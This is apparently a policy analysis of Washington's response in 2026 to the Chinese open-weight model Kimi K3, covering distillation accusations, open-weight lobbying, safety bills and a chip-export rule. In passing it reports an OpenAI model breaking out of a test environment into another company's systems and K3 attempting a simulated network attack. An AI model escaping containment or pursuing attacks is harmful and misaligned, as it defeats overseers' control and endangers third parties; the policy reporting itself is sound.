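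Three months earlier, a Chinese model as strong as K3 had seemed a long way off. In the April tests behind its eight-month estimate, CAISI scored the best American model at 1,260 points for overall ability and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so the American model's odds were about 12 times as high. Chow (2026) reported in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that after K3 and a new model from Alibaba, the American lead seemed to have shrunk from months to weeks, which surprised many in Washington.

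The gap probably hadn't shrunk that far. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi put the model at least four months behind the best closed models, and more likely six, which is close to the range in Ro Khanna's letter that August. K3 also undercut its American rivals by far less than R1 had undercut its own. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, found that K3 cost 94 cents per task on its main index, against $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.80 for Opus 4.8.

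The joint British and American test of K3's hacking ability, published on 23 July, included evidence for both sides. UK AISI and CAISI gave the model 41 tasks in which it had to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best models did so in 20 of the tasks on average. However, it completed a simulated attack on a small company network in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. K3 was therefore less dangerous than the best American models at full strength, but anyone could soon have it without the protections that American companies put on theirs.

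### Proposals that were already waiting

Two large safety proposals were under consideration before anyone in Washington had heard of K3. On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. The bill would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind every six months and freeze state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). CAISI would oversee a network of approved auditors.

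Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the draft offered a federal standard in return for preempting state laws. House Democrats still rejected it within hours, and a safety group told Roll Call that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026) explains that the sponsors released the draft to gather comments before introducing a bill.

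Anthropic's plan followed on 10 June and went further, as it would let the government block or delay a release that posed a catastrophic risk. Quartz (2026) reported that the plan would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, the same threshold as the EU's AI Act, if the developer earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research. Independent testers would check for biological weapons risks, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control, and AI that speeds up the development of more AI. Penalties would depend on a company's worldwide revenue. In the plan, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it was more confident about some parts than others.

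Calls for a slowdown also predate K3. The company had called for an "option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", which the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* covered alongside the government's order against Fable 5.

So do plans to punish Chinese developers. A government panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, a register of foreign companies to which Americans need a licence to export certain goods. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported on 17 June that the administration had not acted because it wanted to avoid friction with Beijing.

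### Five days of argument about China

David Sacks reacted first, in a post on Friday 17 July. He complained that America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on new data centres and the push for federal agencies to approve models before release. Axios read the post as a response to Anthropic's plan. Sacks allowed for "targeted" measures against specific risks but did not say what they would be.

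On Sunday Sacks wrote that the leading closed laboratories "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". He meant OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models nobody can download. This objection was consistent with his opposition to both approval rules for American models and efforts to keep Chinese models out. Someone who cared only about beating China could oppose the approval rules and still want to keep Chinese models out.

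Others in his circle disagreed. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had become head of strategic futures at OpenAI, called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", arguing that they discourage investment in the frontier because they give everyone nearly the same thing for free. *What will the White House do about China's new open weight AI* (Nusca, 2026) reports that a Pentagon under secretary insulted Ball on social media over the weekend.

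*Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) reports that Ball also expected the administration to create a diffuse "regulatory risk" around Chinese models rather than ban them outright. A company choosing a model for its product would have to consider that the government might later sanction the maker or bar it from federal contracts. Many companies would pay more for an American model to avoid that risk.

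By Monday 20 July there was evidence that officials were considering such methods. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) described four ideas that parts of the administration had considered in 2025: putting Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, publishing an intelligence warning about them, making American hosts of Chinese models liable for security breaches, and using supply-chain rules against the models. Officials who disliked regulation had blocked all four. Some of those officials had since left, and K3 revived the effort. One source called what was happening "slower and more durable" than a ban, and mentioned purchasing rules, threats of blacklisting and public pressure on companies that used Chinese models.

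The law made this indirect approach attractive. Stout notes that an Entity List designation does not stop anyone from downloading a file the company has already published. The president's emergency powers over foreign commerce do not cover informational materials, and courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. The government could much more easily pressure the cloud companies that host a model or the contractors that build with it.

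Regulatory risk is also hard to measure. If a bank drops K3 because of a threat that officials never carry out, there will be no statute or order to show it, and the outcome will look like absorption even though the Chinese company has lost a customer.

### Did Moonshot copy Fable?

On Wednesday 22 July the White House accused Moonshot of theft. Michael Kratsios said the company had built K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable on a large scale, using a platform designed to avoid detection. He also said it had used servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *White House*). The United States does not allow sales of these chips to Chinese firms. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote within hours that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for distillation that amounted to theft.

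Moonshot denied distilling K3 from other models and attributed K3's abilities to the company's own innovations. The timing supports the denial, at least for Fable. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought Fable had come out too late for distillation from it to have influenced K3 much. Anthropic released Fable on 9 June and then had to switch it off for 18 days, so outsiders could have used it for less than three weeks before K3 appeared.

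An earlier accusation by Anthropic is harder to dismiss. The company said that three Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot, had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. K3 could therefore have drawn on older Claude models even if it drew nothing from Fable. The blogger thezvi thought K3 was "somewhat distilled", while Greg Brockman of OpenAI said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had learned from OpenAI's models.

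In CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* (2026), China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations baseless and an example of "hegemonic behavior in the AI sphere". The ministry also pointed to the short interval between the American and Chinese releases. It said many American companies distil Chinese models, so the same statement both denied the practice and called it normal. The ministry promised to take all necessary measures if Washington harmed China's interests.

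The accusation mattered for regulation because it changed what the government would be punishing. Kratsios praised "legitimate" distillation and open models and objected only to covert copying on an industrial scale. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) presented this as a way to act against Chinese companies without restricting open weights in general. The objection did not concern K3's safety, and it would not have applied to a Chinese company that trained an equally capable model without covert copying, even if that model had no safeguards.

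### The defence of open weights

American companies depended on Chinese models far more than they had in January 2025, so a ban would have hurt them too. The number that did is less clear. In a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Senator Tom Cotton's office cited a report that nearly 80% of American start-ups build applications on Chinese models. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) attributes a similar figure to Andreessen Horowitz, but applies it only to start-ups that use open models, a much smaller group. If both numbers come from the same estimate, the letter overstates it.

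Cotton, a Republican, also worried specifically about the coding tool Cursor, which had an agent based on a Kimi model and which large defence contractors used to write software for the military.

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, became the best-known opponent of a ban. He used his first post on X, on 24 July, to defend open models. Three days later, on the day Moonshot released K3's weights, 179 AI companies signed a letter asking the administration not to restrict Chinese open-weight models. Google, Amazon, SpaceX and OpenAI joined later. The signatories asked for continued access "with proportionate safeguards", but they did not all want the same ones.

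OpenAI's signature is surprising because it and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals on national security grounds, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises New York Times reporting. OpenAI told the newspaper that open and closed models both had a role, and that Chinese progress was a reason for a national framework. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, thought the dispute was mostly about money and market power, and most participants' positions do match their business interests. Nvidia sells chips to companies that run open models, while OpenAI and Anthropic lose customers to those models.

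Anthropic did not sign. It opposed a "blanket ban on open-weights models" but wanted measures to stop companies in authoritarian states from distilling American models. It also proposed safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

### The same test for every model

Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) centres on the last of those proposals and also criticises Anthropic for using unproven accusations against its competitors. Under the proposal, a model could enter the American market only after passing tests for hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control. Testing would continue after release, and regulators could withdraw a model if they found a new problem. Chinese and American developers would face the same rules. A company that believed a rival had stolen its work could complain to the International Trade Commission, which can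 already keep infringing products out of the country.

China could hardly object in principle, since it screens both American and Chinese models before public release, though mostly for political content. The joint test of K3 had shown that American officials could assess a Chinese model within a week. The essay argues that a neutral international agency trusted by both governments would eventually be preferable.

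This is the clearest answer anyone gave to Sacks. If a testing rule covers every model sold in America, a Chinese company gains no advantage there by ignoring it. The answer works less well outside the United States, where a Chinese developer could sell an untested model while its American competitor waited for results. It also doesn't address copies people have already downloaded.

K3 also complicates the choice of what the test should measure. It was weaker at hacking than American models already on sale, but it did badly on safeguards. Users can strip the safeguards from any open-weight model, so even a careful developer might not pass a test of them. A standard that accounted for this removal could also block strong American open models, which the White House wanted to encourage.

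### The other news that week

On 21 July, five days after K3's release, OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and entered another company's systems. The timing makes K3's effect on support for safety rules harder to isolate, because a politician who called for tighter control of AI after that date might have been responding to either event or to both.

The five days in between are the only period that shows the response to K3 alone. The public argument then was almost entirely about approval rules, open weights and China, and the new ideas were aimed at Chinese companies. The new safety bills came afterwards. This fits the view that K3 alone would have produced redirection, but the absence of safety bills in those five days is weaker evidence than it might seem, because bills usually take longer to write.

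Two Democrats and two Republicans publicly led the bills introduced on Thursday 23 July. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to be able to cut off users, suspend a model or shut it down completely. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so in an emergency, starting with milder steps such as slowing the model. The bill covers systems built with more than $100 million of computing power at companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. Ignoring a shutdown order could cost a company up to $20 million a day.

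An OpenAI cyber incident prompted the House AI "kill switch" bill, as the headline of the announcement from Rep. Ted Lieu's office shows (*House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). Lieu also cited the hacking abilities of Anthropic's models. The announcement doesn't mention K3 or Moonshot, and the bill would do little about open-weight models like K3.

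Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the other bill, Obernolte's FRONTIER Act, which would require the largest developers to undergo independent audits, report serious incidents and assess catastrophic risks. The bill came from the draft Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026), so neither K3 nor the OpenAI incident can have inspired its main contents, though either could have affected its timing. According to the sponsors' summary, the bill would set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). This suggests that some form of preemption survived.

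A week after K3's release, Obernolte, a Republican who had questioned witnesses about state AI laws at the DeepSeek hearing, used competition with China to argue for audits. He said the bill would ensure that the United States "remains the global leader in AI".

On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. An international effort addresses the objection that slowing down would let a rival get ahead, because if the US and China slow down together and can check on each other, neither has to give up its position.

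Chatham House argued that the OpenAI incident was that week's most important news. The model that broke out was American and ran in an American data centre, so neither a ban on Chinese AI nor sanctions over distillation would have prevented the incident. The June order's review would not have helped either, because it is voluntary and applies shortly before release, while the model broke out during internal testing.

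### From threats to a chip rule

Observers at first expected Washington to act quickly against Chinese companies. On 24 July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the administration seemed certain to put some of them on the Entity List. It did not do so that summer. Susie Wiles, Bessent and Lutnick spent weeks debating sanctions, a blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the developers. After the protests from Silicon Valley, they turned to making American models more competitive. Industry officials expected no severe measures before Xi Jinping's visit in September. Similar diplomatic concerns had held up the blacklist in June.

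The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a chip restriction that took effect on 19 November. Data centres anywhere in the world now need a licence if they use advanced American chips to provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. The rule also requires licences for sales of such chips to Thailand, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

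Two facts suggest that K3 influenced the rule. Kratsios had said that Moonshot used its forbidden chips in Thailand, and the Treasury, whose head had threatened sanctions in July, helped write the rule. But officials had been investigating the use of chips through foreign subsidiaries for months before K3, and in January the House had voted to close the remote access gap. The bureau's announcement does not name any Chinese company. K3 probably strengthened the case for a rule that part of the government already wanted.

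### The slowdown debate

In July, company heads were still arguing that they could not slow down because China would catch up. K3 made that argument easier to make, but in September Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk supported him, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026).

Politicians to their left wanted more regulation. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that month to outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development. The bill has not become law, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026).

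Amodei turned the September call into a legislative proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The proposal would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposed a general pause.

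A 90-day wait would use up at least half of a three-to-six-month lead if it delayed the next model by the full 90 days. The delay might be shorter, because engineers could keep working with older models. But Amodei was proposing a longer wait than the 30 days in Trump's June order at a time when the lead looked shorter.

Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", the same charge he had made in July. He meant that large companies were trying to shape rules to keep out smaller competitors. President Trump also resisted a slowdown, arguing that it would benefit China.

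| Measure | Kind | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions or blacklisting over distillation | Rival-directed restriction | Threatened in July, put off that summer |
| Commerce rule on remote access to chips | Rival-directed restriction | In effect from 19 November |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Safety provision | Introduced on 23 July |
| FRONTIER Act | Safety provision | Sent to two House committees on 23 July |
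| Sanders and Casar's superintelligence ban | Safety provision | Introduced in September, not enacted |
| Amodei's plan for frontier laboratories | Safety provision | Proposal |

The chip rule is the only measure in the table that took effect. When Congress returned in September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no action on the bill since its referral to committee. In November, Amodei was still asking for mandatory tests that the bill would have introduced. The voluntary review from June remained the government's main way to examine a model before release.

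### Why the race argument did not end the safety debate

In both 2025 and 2026, a Chinese model caused alarm, politicians threatened its maker, and the legal result was a restriction aimed at China. But what people asked for was quite different. After R1, supporters of safety rules mostly asked for voluntary testing or better knowledge of foreign models, and the strongest federal bill appeared eight months later. After K3, two bipartisan bills with binding duties appeared within a week, and by September the heads of the leading companies wanted to slow down.

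This was partly a coincidence of timing. The OpenAI incident gave supporters of regulation an American example that had nothing to do with China, and it came while K3 was still in the news. Mythos and the order against Fable had already made regulation easier to support. By July the government had told a company to withdraw a model, so requiring an off switch no longer sounded extreme.

K3 also made it harder for politicians to please everyone by targeting Chinese AI. In 2025 they could ban DeepSeek from government phones at almost no cost to American business. By July 2026 a serious restriction on Chinese models would have raised costs for thousands of American companies, and Nvidia, Google and Amazon were prepared to say so. People who agreed that America must win disagreed about whether using cheap Chinese models was compatible with that goal. Council on Foreign Relations experts observed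 that nobody in Washington was trying to ban open weights as such, which left officials looking for a rule that would restrict Moonshot without affecting anyone else.

Safety proposals had changed too, and several were now designed to address the race argument. The Just Security plan would extend testing to Chinese models, the employees asked in their letter for an international effort, and Obernolte offered companies one national standard in return for audits. In 2024, opponents of SB 1047 could warn that a state law would bind only Americans, but that objection is weaker against a rule that covers every model on the market.

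K3 also gave voters little reason to reconsider what they wanted from regulation, since more than half of Americans already thought China was level with or ahead of the United States in AI.

The September calls are the hardest part of the episode to explain with the race model, in which a shrinking lead makes the leader less careful. In that model, each team decides alone how careful to be. Amodei's November proposal would have bound all the leading American laboratories at once, so none of them would have lost ground to another by being careful. It could not bind Moonshot, and Sacks and Trump kept returning to that part of the race.
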